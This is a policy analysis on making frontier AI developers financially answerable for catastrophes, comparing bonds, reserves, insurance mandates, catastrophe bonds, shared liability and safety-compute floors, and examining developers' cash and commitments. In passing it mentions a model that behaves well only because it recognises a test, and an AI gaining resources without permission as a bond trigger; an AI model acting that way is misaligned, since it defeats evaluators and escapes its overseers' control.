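Some of the best evidence on bonds comes from Texas. An oil well that has stopped producing can pollute groundwater unless its owner plugs it, and a small driller could avoid the cost of plugging by going bankrupt. In 2001 Texas made every oil and gas producer post cash or a surety bond. As Boomhower (2015) explains in *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets*, a surety insurer promises to pay the state, up to a limit, for environmental costs that a bankrupt driller leaves behind. Firms with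 poor safety records or weak finances pay higher premiums.

Each driller had to comply when it next renewed its yearly licence. Renewal months depended on the date of a firm's first application, so similar firms came under the rule at different times, which let Boomhower compare them. The rule pushed about 6% of producers out of the market immediately. These firms were mostly small and were more likely to have bad environmental records. Among the firms that stayed, the smallest 80% cut their oil production by about 4%, while the rest kept producing as before.

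The following exit rates come from Boomhower's *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"*. Each year runs from March to February, and firms came under the new rule during the second year.

| Size of firm | Left in the year from March 2001 | Left in the year from March 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% |
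| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% |

Environmental results improved too. Departing firms abandoned about 16 unplugged wells a month before the rule and about 3 a month afterwards. Violations of water protection rules fell noticeably among small drillers but not among large ones, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019). They fell partly because the worst firms left. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) found that most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better records.

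A similar rule could still affect frontier developers, even though the largest firms in Texas barely reacted, because what matters is a firm's size relative to the harm it could cause. A large driller can usually afford to plug its wells, but an AI developer facing a $300bn claim is in the position of a small driller. The main difference is that Texas could lose hundreds of tiny producers without losing much oil, since the smallest fifth had yearly revenues below about $27,000. If a bond rule drove out one of perhaps five frontier developers, that would be a major event, and its models might end up with another owner.

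The bonds also changed behaviour but did not cover cleanup costs. They paid for only a sixth of Texas's cleanup costs in 2015, according to the Pulitzer Center (2021). Ho found in *Managing Environmental Liability* that required bonds were below the average plugging cost in 11 of 13 states. Texas's bill for abandoned wells is now a record $202m, partly because the wells are deeper and plugging costs more, according to Cowan's *Liability for Texas orphan wells soars* (2026). A reserve for AI could fall behind costs much sooner, since models change far more quickly than oil wells.

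Drillers can get around such rules by selling their wells. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman) found that owners often sell wells that earn little, especially to firms with low revenue, and that these wells are then less likely to be plugged. A developer might similarly move a risky model into an affiliate with few assets. *Too Liable To Regulate* (Macey, Baer and Drall, 2026) also describes firms with so much environmental liability that officials avoid enforcing the law against them, apparently because a bankruptcy would leave the state with the cleanup.

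Utah has tried to address the complaint that safe firms pay as much as risky ones. EDF's *States are taking action to stop future orphaned wells* (2026) reports that companies there must now post larger bonds if more of their wells are at risk of being abandoned, while lower-risk operators can keep paying lower rates. Utah can count wells and measure their output, but an AI regulator has no equally simple way to tell which developer is riskier.

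### Nuclear power

The cost of dismantling a nuclear plant is certain and fairly predictable. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires reactor owners to show that they will have the money, usually by paying into an outside trust while the plant is earning. A formula based on the reactor's type and power sets the minimum amount. Because the trust is separate from the owner's other assets, the money should still be there if the owner goes bankrupt.

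If an AI developer failed, predictable work would also remain, such as guarding its model weights and shutting down its systems safely, and someone would have to keep paying staff who understood the models. Continuing the example developer's present safety work for a year would require $1.2bn for compute, plus salaries. Segregated cash seems better used for this than for compensating catastrophe victims, because the regulator can estimate the amount needed and the firm can afford it.

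The second cost is accidents, for which private insurers in 1957 would cover only $60m per plant. Congress therefore passed the Price-Anderson Act, which promised up to $500m more from the government. An industry pool later replaced that promise. Today the owner of a large plant carries $500m of private insurance, which is roughly a quarter less than the 1957 amount after inflation. If an accident costs more, every owner must contribute up to about $166m per reactor, in yearly instalments of about $25m. Together, the insurance and the contributions from roughly 95 reactors provide about $16bn.

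The instalments keep one owner's accident from bankrupting the others. But owners contribute the same amount whether their reactors are run well or badly, and the law caps the industry's liability at the size of the pool, so victims of a larger disaster would depend on Congress for the rest. The pool is also untested. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, in which a reactor core partly melted, cost insurers about $70m and never drew on the pool.

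Nuclear power is also the best evidence that insurers can cover a risk without a loss history. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, reports that by the 1970s nuclear insurers estimated one serious incident in every 400 years of reactor operation, while the latest government report at the time estimated one in every 20,000. The insurers were right to within about a factor of ten. Trout adds that AI is easier to study than reactors were, because anyone can attack a live system in a test at little cost. That's true of misuse and everyday errors, but less true of a model that behaves well because it recognises the test.

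Even an insurer with a good estimate might not want to sell the cover. After the September 2001 attacks cost insurers $32.5bn, they limited terrorism cover or stopped selling it, and the government had to step in. According to Trout, OpenAI and Anthropic already can't buy enough cover for lawsuits over harms much smaller than a catastrophe. So a law that required $100bn of insurance would probably act as a ban, unless the government or the industry supplied the cover.

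### Bank-style rules for AI

A former investment-bank trader who now works on explainable AI has proposed rules modelled on those for bank trading desks. A developer would hold a percentage of its revenue from selling AI, based on how capable its models were and how well outsiders could check them. The rate would be 1% to 3% for narrow systems with mostly verified outputs, 5% to 10% for general models that had passed outside testing, and 20% to 35% or more for highly capable models that nobody could verify. The proposal uses the language of bank capital, but it would work as a reserve because the firm would set money aside.

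For the example developer, with $40bn of revenue, the top tier would require a reserve of $8bn to $14bn, and the middle tier $2bn to $4bn. Going from a 20% requirement to a 10% one would free $4bn and save $240m a year, which would repay a $1bn safety programme in just over four years. That is a much stronger incentive than a flat reserve gives the same firm, provided the programme moves it to a lower tier. The proposal also relies on shareholders, who would mark down a company that had to tie up more of its income.

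Shavell notes that one reason for bank rules is that depositors can't judge a bank's risk. People who might be harmed by an AI system can't judge its risk either, and unlike depositors they never chose the firm. This weakens the critics' objection that banks hold capital because they lend out other people's money and can bring each other down, while AI developers have no depositors.

The bigger difficulty is measuring the risk. A bank can lose about as much as it has lent, so a percentage of its loans is a sensible reserve, but a developer's revenue doesn't limit the harm its models could do. A model used only for internal research earns no revenue and would need no reserve, even if it were the firm's most dangerous. The tiers also depend on tests of misalignment (a model pursuing aims its makers didn't intend), which aren't yet reliable enough for decisions involving billions of dollars.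 The proposer accepts that proofs about a model's outputs would not be enough, and would add behavioural tests and attempts by outsiders to break the system.

### Catastrophe bonds

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) suggests that developers bypass insurers and transfer risk to investors in the capital markets, as the insurance industry already does for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors would put money into a separate legal entity, and the developer would pay them for taking the risk. If a defined AI disaster happened, the money would go to cover the damage. Otherwise, the investors would get it back.

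The proposal assumes that investors would lose 2% of their money in an average year. They would want a return well above 2%, because that estimate is uncertain. Past catastrophe bonds suggest adding four to six times the expected loss for a risk this unfamiliar, which gives a yearly price of 2% + (4 to 6) × 2%, or 10% to 14%. If five developers each paid $10m a year, they could support $350m to $500m of cover. Even if the market grew to between $3bn and $5bn within years, as projected in the proposal, it would cover less than 2% of a $300bn harm.

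The price would rise or fall with an independent index of each developer's safety practices, so careful firms would pay less. This is attractive, but the index would require the same hard judgments about safety as any audit. The proposal also needs a definition of disaster. If payment depended on a court awarding damages, victims might wait years. A measurable trigger, such as an AI system gaining access to resources without permission, would lead to quick payment, but it might release money when nobody had been harmed or fail to release it when many people had.

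Investors like hurricane bonds partly because hurricanes don't usually affect the stock market. An AI disaster would probably send AI shares down at the same time as AI disaster bonds lost value. AI Frontiers suggests that investors could protect themselves by betting against technology shares, and adds that if nobody bought the bonds, regulators would learn something about how the market saw the risk. But investors could also stay away simply because the bonds were new.

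### Making rivals pay

Friedman proposes that when a developer can't pay for a catastrophe, the other frontier developers should cover the rest. American states already do something like this when an insurance company fails. Each firm's share would depend on its riskiness, estimated from measures such as its compute, model size and AI revenue.

Suppose five developers like the example one each have $30bn and a 1% yearly chance of causing $300bn of harm. Under ordinary strict liability, each has an expected loss of $0.3bn a year. Under Friedman's rule, each also loses its $30bn if any of the other four has a disaster, which raises its expected loss to about $1.5bn a year. A safety tool that halved the risk at every firm would cut its inventor's expected yearly loss by $0.15bn under ordinary liability and by about $0.75bn under Friedman's rule. Friedman's rule would therefore give firms a good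 reason to share their safety methods for free, which a spending floor doesn't.

The rule does less to make a firm itself more careful. A developer that caused a disaster would lose its $30bn either way, so it would gain nothing extra from reducing only its own risk. Friedman expects rivals to put pressure on each other, for example by forming a mutual insurer that charged unsafe members more. Firms might take more risks if they expected others to pay, but making the responsible firm spend everything it has first mostly addresses this. If it would be better to keep that firm in business, Friedman suggests that the others' payments could be loans that it has to repay.

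Measures such as compute and revenue mostly reflect size, so a careful large developer might owe more than a reckless small one. Under the rule, one firm's mistake could also bankrupt four others, including the firms best able to limit the damage. Capping contributions and collecting them in instalments, as the Price-Anderson Act does, would prevent that but leave less for victims. With a cap of $5bn each, four rivals would contribute $20bn instead of $120bn.

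### Strict liability without proof of funds

The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* is a model state bill from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. It would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, which includes 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1bn of property damage or major disruption of critical infrastructure. A developer couldn't defend itself by showing that the model acted on its own. Everyone in the chain of development would be liable for the whole amount, including the maker of a base model that another company modified. That would partly close the loophole that drillers use when they sell old wells to poorer firms.

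The bill does not require developers to hold insurance, post a bond or show that they can pay. A firm with $30bn that owed $300bn could pay at most $30bn. The bill also covers companies that control a developer and manage its AI work day to day, so a rich parent company might have to pay, but passive investors and lenders would not.

One clause of the bill could even make insurance harder to get. It voids any contract that requires someone other than a frontier developer to compensate a frontier developer for liability under the act. The clause is evidently meant to stop developers from passing the cost of liability to their customers, but an insurance policy is also such a contract, so a literal reading might void the policies that would pay victims. A legislature that adopted the bill should probably exempt insurers from this clause.

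The next table compares how much money would be available for victims' claims if the example developer caused $300bn of harm. The last column assumes the firm has already spent all the cash it was free to spend.

| Rule | Developer still has $30bn | Developer has run out of free cash |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability alone | $30bn | Nothing, unless a parent or another developer pays |
| $4bn reserve | $30bn | $4bn |
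| Bank-style reserve, top tier | $30bn | $8bn to $14bn |
| Catastrophe bonds at their opening size | Up to $30.5bn | Up to $0.5bn |
| Shared liability with four similar firms | $150bn | $120bn |

### A narrow insurance mandate

In a 2025 analysis, Trout gives two conditions under which insurers make their customers safer, even though insurance tempts customers to be careless. The first is that firms were taking too little care before they were insured, for example because they were judgment-proof, overconfident or under competitive pressure. The second is that the insurer is able and motivated to monitor its customers. The first condition fits catastrophes well but everyday product errors poorly, because customers already punish those errors.

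Trout therefore wants a compulsory policy that covers only catastrophic risks, preferably from a single specialised insurer that the developers own together. Under this proposal, a developer could not use a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because the same company would then both take the risk and check it. The nuclear industry has a jointly owned insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, alongside a pool of commercial insurers. Trout attributes part of the more than tenfold fall in critical incidents at American reactors to insurers' inspections and safety ratings.

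A mutual would solve part of the copying problem, because an insurer that covers every developer gains when all of them adopt a safety method. Trout compares it to a fire insurer that covers a whole neighbourhood. A mutual wouldn't bring in much new money, though. Five developers with $30bn each would still have $150bn between them, and they might all be short of cash at once after a disaster. The developers' own staff would also sit on the mutual's board, which could make it reluctant to punish a member for something the others did too. If the industry refused to form a mutual, Trout would have the government more or less force commercial insurers to offer cover jointly, at higher premiums.

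Whether insurance would work better than a spending floor depends on the kind of safety work. An insurer that could inspect a developer would have good reason to demand better security and tests before each release, and it could drop a requirement that turned out to be useless, which a percentage fixed by statute does not allow. A spending floor can immediately fund research on controlling models that don't exist yet. An insurer would have less reason to pay for that research, because it might take ten years to reduce any claims, and developers could switch insurers in the meantime.

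## Could AI developers afford such requirements?

Anthropic could probably afford any of the research compute minimums discussed so far, at least for the next year or two. OpenAI could afford one mainly by reassigning chips it already pays for, and a small developer might not be able to do even that. Affordability depends less on how much a firm earns than on how much cash it holds and how much of its spending is already committed.

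### Anthropic's cash and commitments

Anthropic has published the most, because it listed its shares in November 2026. In the first half of the year it had $16.3bn of revenue and spent $8.9bn on compute and infrastructure, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). In the third quarter alone revenue reached $16.96bn, but an operating profit of $974m in the second quarter turned into a loss of $567m, as The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO* reports. That loss includes a $2bn charge for a donation-matching programme, which cost no cash. Without it, the company would have made about $1.4bn. (The far larger net losses in the headlines come mostly from accounting revaluations.)

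Anthropic held about $132bn in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026). The blogger thezvi points out that this is nearly as much as it had ever raised from investors. In November, its base offering was 980 million shares at $83 each, or about $81bn, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). If all of that went to the company, it now has more than $200bn.

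The cost to Anthropic of a safety spending floor depends on how much it spends on research compute. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.9bn of its first-half compute spending went to training, research and internal use, an annual rate of $11.9bn. The next table assumes that 6% of this already goes to safety, the share Anthropic measured in July.

| Floor on research compute | Safety compute required | Extra needed | Extra as a share of revenue | Cut to other research if chips move | Delay to other research |
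|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1.2bn | $0.5bn | 1.5% | 4% | Under 2 weeks |
| 20% | $2.4bn | $1.7bn | 5% | 15% | 6 weeks |
| 33% | $3.9bn | $3.2bn | 10% | 29% | 13 weeks |

The last column assumes that research compute doubles every six months, the growth rate that Gan uses and that Anthropic's spending matched in the year to mid-2026. At that rate, a developer that gives up 15% of its other research compute reaches any given level of that compute six weeks later than it otherwise would.

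These amounts are already out of date, though the percentages have changed less. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that nine-month compute expenses rose by $14.4bn, or 329%, which implies about $9.8bn for the third quarter. If research kept the same share of compute expenses, a 20% floor would now require about $3.6bn of extra safety compute a year, still about 5% of revenue.

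The cost to the company depends heavily on where the chips come from. Anthropic used only $2.4bn of compute to serve paying customers in the first half, so taking $1.7bn a year from them would remove over a third of their compute. If revenue fell in proportion, the company would lose $11bn a year. Free users' compute cost at most $1.3bn a year, so diverting all of it would meet the 10% floor but not the 20% one.

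Buying compute at short notice is expensive. Anthropic usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and when demand exceeded its supply in the third quarter, it bought $5bn of short-term compute at prices well above those in its long-term contracts. A safety-spending floor introduced with less than a year's warning would therefore push it towards moving chips out of research. That should be easy, since its prospectus, as quoted by Gan, describes "a single, fungible pool" of compute.

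Anthropic's existing purchase commitments are the bigger threat to its finances. They stood at $895.4bn in the November version of the prospectus, almost all for compute. About $70bn falls due in the year from September 2026, and about $447bn by the end of 2030. The total excludes $125bn to $150bn that Anthropic expects to spend on Google's chips. An earlier estimate of $807bn, which IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) attributes to MarketWatch, combined firm commitments with spending that may never happen.

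CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* reports that Anthropic put the total at $518bn in a September draft, and that it either couldn't cancel about 80% of this spending or would owe it even if it didn't use the capacity. "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference," Anthropic wrote in the draft. The main exception is a contract with SpaceXAI worth up to $120.5bn. Tom's Hardware reports that the contract costs about $3.1bn a month at full delivery, and that either side can end it with 90 days' notice from early 2027.

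Anthropic's commitments could exhaust its cash if its growth stopped. As a rough stress test, suppose its revenue stayed at the third-quarter rate of $68bn a year and its costs other than compute stayed at about $23bn. This is a harsh assumption, since sales had just risen 47% in three months. Anthropic would lose about $25bn in the first year. After that, its commitments average $116bn a year, so it would lose about $71bn a year, and September's cash would run out after about 30 months. Meeting a 20% floor by buying $3.6bn of new compute a year would bring that date forward by about six weeks, and a $10bn reserve would bring it forward by about seven. The money from the share sale would delay it by more than a year. Ending the SpaceXAI contract would roughly halve the later losses, if the commitments total includes that contract, but Anthropic would also lose the chips.

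Some of Anthropic's funding also becomes more expensive if sales are weak. It may issue up to $42bn of notes to Broadcom, a chip designer, to cover lease payments on its equipment. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* reports that the interest rate rises from 9% to 13% if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions. On the full $42bn, the increase would add $1.7bn a year in interest, as much as the 20% floor would cost at the first-half pace.

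### OpenAI, Google and Meta

OpenAI is in a weaker position than Anthropic. Its revenue rose by about half to $10bn in the third quarter, while its operating loss grew from $10.1bn to $10.9bn, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). The loss excludes $2.6bn of share-based pay, and 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026) warns against treating the loss as cash spent. The comparison with Anthropic is slightly unfair because Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners as its own revenue, whereas OpenAI counts only its share of some of these sales, as *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026) explains.

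At that pace OpenAI takes in $40bn a year, the same as the example developer, but its losses are more than 20 times as large. It depends on investors to cover them. Sostav's *Выручка OpenAI в третьем квартале составила $10 млрд* (2026) reports that it raised $11bn in November, the first part of a round that could reach $20bn. If OpenAI used up cash at the rate of its reported losses, the $11bn would last about three months.

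If OpenAI had the example developer's $20bn of research compute and 6% safety share, buying $2.8bn of new safety compute to reach a 20% floor would add about 6% to its annual loss of $44bn. Investors who already fund that loss might well fund the increase. A $4bn reserve would be more awkward, because it would lock up over a third of what the company had just raised. OpenAI might also take compute from non-paying users, who make up more than 90% of its weekly users, but they now bring in some money because ChatGPT has shown adverts since February.

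Google and Meta can pay for AI out of their advertising profits, so none of these rules would threaten them. A floor could help them compete against standalone developers. If Google complied by buying $2.8bn of extra safety compute, its capability research would not shrink, but the example developer's would shrink by 15% if it complied by moving $2.8bn of chips out of that research. Standalone developers also buy much of their compute from competitors. Anthropic's September draft named Amazon, Google and Microsoft as companies that supply its computing and distribute its models while building rival ones. Part of any extra money Anthropic spent on safety compute would become profit for those companies.

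### How long the cash lasts

A firm that loses money can survive for a number of years equal to its free cash divided by its yearly loss. The example developer has $30bn in free cash and loses $2bn a year, so it could survive for 15 years. If its revenue fell by $10bn a year and its costs stayed the same, it would lose $12bn a year and the cash would last 2.5 years.

| Requirement | At today's revenue | After a $10bn fall in revenue |
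|---|---|---|
| None | 15 years | 30 months |
| 20% compute floor, chips moved from research | 15 years | 30 months |
| The same, but slower models lose 5% of sales | 7.5 years | 27 months |
| 20% compute floor, new compute bought | 6 years | 24 months |
| $4bn reserve | 13 years | 26 months |
| $10bn reserve | 10 years | 20 months |

A firm that meets the floor by moving chips to safety work spends no extra cash at first, but it may lose sales later if its models fall behind. The 5% in the table is a guess, and the true figure might be close to zero if rivals slow down by the same amount.

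A developer has to set aside the cash for a reserve on the first day. After 20 months of the slump, the developer with a $10bn reserve would be unable to pay its bills even though it still owned the $10bn. A law could let firms draw on the reserve in a slump, but then the money would be gone just when victims were most likely to need it. Lawmakers would have to decide whether keeping firms solvent matters more than keeping money for victims, and I suspect many would put off the decision until a large employer was about to fail.

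### Does financial strain make firms less safe?

A requirement that brings a developer closer to running out of money could lead it to cut safety work that doesn't count toward the requirement. The best evidence on this comes from airlines and workplaces.

*Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) covers 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. It relates each airline's accidents in a year to its operating margin the year before, controlling for the number and length of flights, the airline's experience, foreign and Alaskan routes, and changes over time that affected all airlines. An airline whose margin was 7.6 percentage points higher, a typical difference in the data, had 7.4% fewer accidents the next year. For an airline with the average accident rate of the early 1980s, that meant 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42.

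That estimate is imprecise because accidents are rare. The link became stronger and more precise when Rose compared each airline only with its own past, which is evidence against the explanation that some airlines have better managers, who are good at both profits and safety. The link also seems to depend on airline size. Among small airlines, one more percentage point of margin went with 4% to 8% fewer reported incidents, such as near collisions, but there was no such link among large airlines. Rose suggests that the regulator may watch large airlines more closely, or that they find it easier to raise money.

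*Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) uses injury records from 2002 to 2009 to compare each of about 25,000 workplaces, owned by 2,251 American firms, with itself over time. When a firm's debt rose by 22% of its assets, injuries the following year were 5.6% higher than average, and injuries serious enough to keep someone off work were 6.5% higher. Firms with more cash had fewer injuries than other firms, but there was no such link between cash and injuries within the same workplace over time.

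Firms with a lot of debt may differ in other ways, so Cohn and Wardlaw also looked at three events that changed some firms' cash and left others alone:

- In 2004 a tax holiday let firms bring foreign profits home at a rate of 5.25% instead of 35%.
- When credit dried up in 2007 and 2008, firms with a lot of debt about to mature had to find cash to repay it.
- Changes in the oil price altered the cash that oil companies could spend on their other businesses.

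The study matched affected workplaces with similar unaffected ones. Injuries generally fell when firms gained cash and rose when they lost it, especially at firms with more debt. A typical rise in cash flow cut injuries by roughly 8% to 12%. The oil evidence is weak because it comes from only 19 firms, but a single hidden cause could explain the whole pattern only if it affected injuries in all three unrelated events.

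Cohn and Wardlaw think safety spending is easy to cut because its benefits come slowly and are hard to measure. Both reasons apply at least as well to research on preventing AI catastrophes. They also discuss an older study that found that firms with more debt broke fewer safety rules. One possible explanation is that firms short of money cut the kinds of safety spending that inspectors don't check. An AI developer short of money might likewise keep up the safety spending it has to report and cut the rest.

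High demand can also weaken safety, and for AI developers it may be a bigger danger than financial strain. Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, found that injuries and rule-breaking at American mines rose with metal prices. An hour spent on safety costs more when the ore is worth more. Injuries fell when mines got extra cash without their output becoming more valuable, which agrees with Cohn and Wardlaw. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times that of a year earlier, so its position looks more like that of a mine in a boom than an airline in trouble. A spending floor helps by stopping a firm from moving chips from safety to more profitable work. A reserve doesn't do this, and it leaves the firm with less cash.

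BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates* describes a study of 133 American carriers from 1990 to 2007, which found that airlines were safest when their results were far above or far below their recent performance. Accidents were most likely when a firm was close to its target, perhaps because a small saving could then be enough to meet it. If that explanation is right, a newly listed AI developer with a quarterly forecast to meet may be a bigger safety concern than one that is plainly losing money.

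### Small developers and the $500m threshold

A second invented developer has $490m of revenue and $1.2bn of research compute, paid for largely by investors. It also devotes 6% of that compute to safety. A 20% floor would require $168m more for safety, or 34% of its revenue, compared with 7% for the example developer. Moving chips to safety work would reduce its other research compute by 15%, the same share as at a larger firm, but a small firm may not be able to work at a smaller scale. If training a competitive model takes $1bn of compute, this developer could do it with the $1.13bn it now has for other research, but not with the $0.96bn it would have left under the floor.

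For a developer with about $490m in revenue, a flat $4bn reserve would be eight times its revenue and would almost certainly force it to leave the market or sell itself. A reserve of 20% of revenue would be only $98m. The small drillers that left Texas under its bond rule tended to have bad records, but nobody knows whether small AI developers are more dangerous than large ones.

SB 53's $500m revenue threshold would exempt this developer from the law's heavier duties, and a spending floor could use the same threshold. But if the developer keeps 50 cents of each extra dollar of sales and has to buy the extra safety compute, crossing the threshold would leave it worse off than staying below unless its revenue reached about $830m. Few Indian firms seemed to dodge a rule that cost them 2% of profit, but a floor that cost a third of revenue would probably tempt firms to game the threshold as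 much as China's tax cut did.

The firm may be able to avoid the law without turning customers away. Suppose it sells $800m of services through cloud companies that keep 40%. Its revenue is $800m under the method Anthropic uses for such sales, but $480m under the method OpenAI uses for some of them, and at $480m the law doesn't apply. A statute with a revenue threshold needs to specify the accounting method.

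A developer that gives away its model weights could also stay under the revenue threshold, because it may earn very little from a model that anyone can download. Yet it can't recall the weights if something goes wrong. SB 53 counts the revenue of affiliated companies, so a rich group can't avoid the threshold by working through a small laboratory. But a start-up with billions from investors and no product would still fall below it.

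Legislators could reduce the sudden jump in requirements at the threshold by exempting the first part of every firm's research compute. If the 20% floor applied only to research compute above $1bn, the small developer would need $40m of safety compute, less than the $72m it already uses. The example developer would need $3.8bn instead of $4bn. Almost all of the extra safety work would still happen, because the largest firms would do nearly all of it.

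### One firm or all of them

Developers' strongest objection is that chips are scarce. Anthropic told investors that the supply of AI would be "limited principally by the availability of compute", so every chip assigned to safety research has some other valuable use. Supporters of a spending floor reply that the cost is small compared with what these firms already spend. A 20% floor would now require Anthropic to spend $3.6bn a year, about 5% of its commitments falling due in the next 12 months. Its compute bill rose by more than that amount between the second and third quarters.

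The reply is fair but leaves out how thin the margins are. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic makes about $5.7bn a year from its operations, excluding the donation charge. New safety compute would take nearly two thirds of that. A company that had just sold shares on the promise of profits would probably move existing chips to safety work instead and accept the six-week delay.

Whether six weeks matters depends on what rivals do. This example assumes that five equal developers compete for a prize worth $500bn. As in the earlier race calculation, it also assumes that a firm's performance grows with the square root of its research compute and that its chance of winning equals its share of total performance.

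| Who cuts capability research by 15% | Chance of winning for a firm that cuts | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 20% | None |
| One firm, voluntarily | 18.7% | $6.3bn |
| All five, by law | 20% | None |
| Four by law, one outside the law's reach | 19.7% | $1.7bn |

If a law misses one competitor, it still costs each firm it covers about a quarter of what acting alone would cost. These figures leave out any harm that a slower race prevents, and the costs would be much higher if the best model took the whole market.

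This is roughly how Anthropic has described its own position. As thezvi reads the October prospectus, the company would let outside evaluators work inside it whatever its rivals did, but saw little point in other measures to slow development unless the whole industry took them. It also told investors that it would lose to rivals if it didn't use AI to speed up its own research. But Gan notes that in the same document the company reports delaying releases and limiting launches to give safety measures time to keep up, so it does accept some disadvantages on its own.

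The closest thing to a joint commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, in which six AI and chip companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment. According to Gan, the accord doesn't set any amount of compute for safety research.

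## How do opaque assets and valuations affect these requirements?

A regulator can only require a percentage of something it can measure, and an AI developer's value is unusually hard to measure. Within two weeks in November 2026, press reports valued Anthropic at between about $1tn and $1.75tn, partly because its share price was rising and partly because of disagreement about which shares to count. A spending floor can avoid this problem if it is set as a percentage of compute. A reserve or capital requirement usually can't, because it has to be related to what the firm owns, earns or owes.

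### Assets without a clear price

A frontier developer's most valuable asset is probably its model weights. Developers almost never sell the weights of their best models, so there are few past sales to compare. A buyer would also need chips to run them and staff who understood them, and would have little time to profit before newer models made the weights less valuable. For example, Tom's Hardware reports that Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September, cut customers' cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5. A regulator might also want to block the sale, since a careless new owner could do more harm with the weights than with any other asset. It is therefore safest for a capital requirement to value the weights at zero.

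Chips can be sold, but their price falls as better ones arrive, and a firm's accounts don't have to follow the price. Suppose the example developer buys $12bn of chips. If it writes them off evenly over six years, it records a cost of $2bn a year, and the chips still count as an $8bn asset after two years. If it writes them off over three years, it records a cost of $4bn a year, and the chips count as a $4bn asset after two years. The choice changes the firm's apparent wealth by $4bn, but neither asset value shows what the chips would sell for.

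Lenders seem to doubt the resale value too. UA.News describes a $63bn deal in which banks and the investment firm Blackstone finance a new company that will buy Broadcom's chips and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic from 2027. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom must cover any gap between the sale price and 72.5% of the amount still outstanding. If $40bn were outstanding and the equipment sold for $15bn, Broadcom would pay $14bn and the lenders would lose $11bn. Andrew Giudici of the ratings agency KBRA thinks these chips, which Google designed for a narrower group of users, would be harder to lease again than Nvidia's.

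The new company will own the equipment and owe the debt. Under American accounting rules, a lease appears on the tenant's balance sheet only once it begins, and a contract to buy cloud computing in future years normally doesn't appear there at all. More than $310bn of Anthropic's commitments are purchase contracts of this kind, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1*. A capital requirement based only on the balance sheet would miss these contracts, even though they would exhaust Anthropic's cash in a slump.

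### Suppliers who own shares

Google and Amazon sell computing to Anthropic and are also among its major investors, The Indian Express notes. In the November share sale, business partners including Broadcom, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft agreed to buy another $26bn of stock privately, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). OpenAI has similar ties. Cape Fear Advisors calculate in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* that close to half of OpenAI's $34bn of costs in one year went to Microsoft, one of its investors.

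These arrangements can make a valuation less reliable. Suppose a chip supplier pays $1bn for 1% of the example developer, and in return the developer orders an extra $1bn of chips, on which the supplier makes $0.4bn of profit. The reported valuation would be $100bn, but the supplier would break even at a valuation of $60bn. There is no sign that Anthropic's suppliers overpaid, and ordinary investors later paid more than the private rounds had implied. But a regulator can't tell from the price alone whether a supplier has overpaid.

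These ties could also get the firms backing a developer into trouble along with it. Broadcom could owe about $43bn under its guarantee, and would have to pay when demand for AI chips had probably collapsed. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a professor at Columbia Business School, told Fortune that supplier guarantees may reduce the risk to individual lenders while concentrating it in the wider financial system.

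### What a share price would do to a reserve

Before November, a few large deals set Anthropic's price. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic raised $65bn in May at a valuation of $965bn, including the new money. Investors bought less than 7% of the company, and their price determined the value of the rest. Between rounds there were only private trades. *Anthropic's S-1*, published by Augment, a marketplace for such shares, warns that price indications may come from limited trading and that nobody should rely on them as fair value.

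Prices from private rounds also tend to be too high, because the newest investors usually get better terms than other shareholders. In *Squaring venture capital valuations with reality*, Gornall and Strebulaev (2020) studied 135 American start-ups with reported valuations above $1bn. They used the companies' legal filings to find what each class of share would receive in good and bad outcomes, then valued each class separately with an option-pricing model. Reported valuations averaged 48% above fair value, and 14 companies' valuations were more than double it.

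In 2014, for example, the payments company Square sold 9.7m shares at $15.46 each. Multiplying that price by all 388m shares and options gave the reported valuation of $6bn. But the new investors were promised at least $15.46 a share if another company bought Square and at least $18.56 if it listed on the stock market, ahead of every other shareholder. Other shares had weaker protection or none. Gornall and Strebulaev estimated that the whole company was worth $2.2bn, and a year later it listed at $9 a share. They also found that the rocket company SpaceX raised its headline valuation by 36% in 2008 by promising new investors double their money back, while its fair value fell by 67%.

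Correcting Anthropic's $965bn valuation for the average overstatement of 48% would reduce it to about $650bn. That estimate is probably too low, since the public paid far more for ordinary shares six months later. But a developer could use special terms to inflate its valuation and meet a capital requirement measured by market value. If the law instead required a reserve of 1% of market value, the developer would want a low valuation and could drop the special terms.

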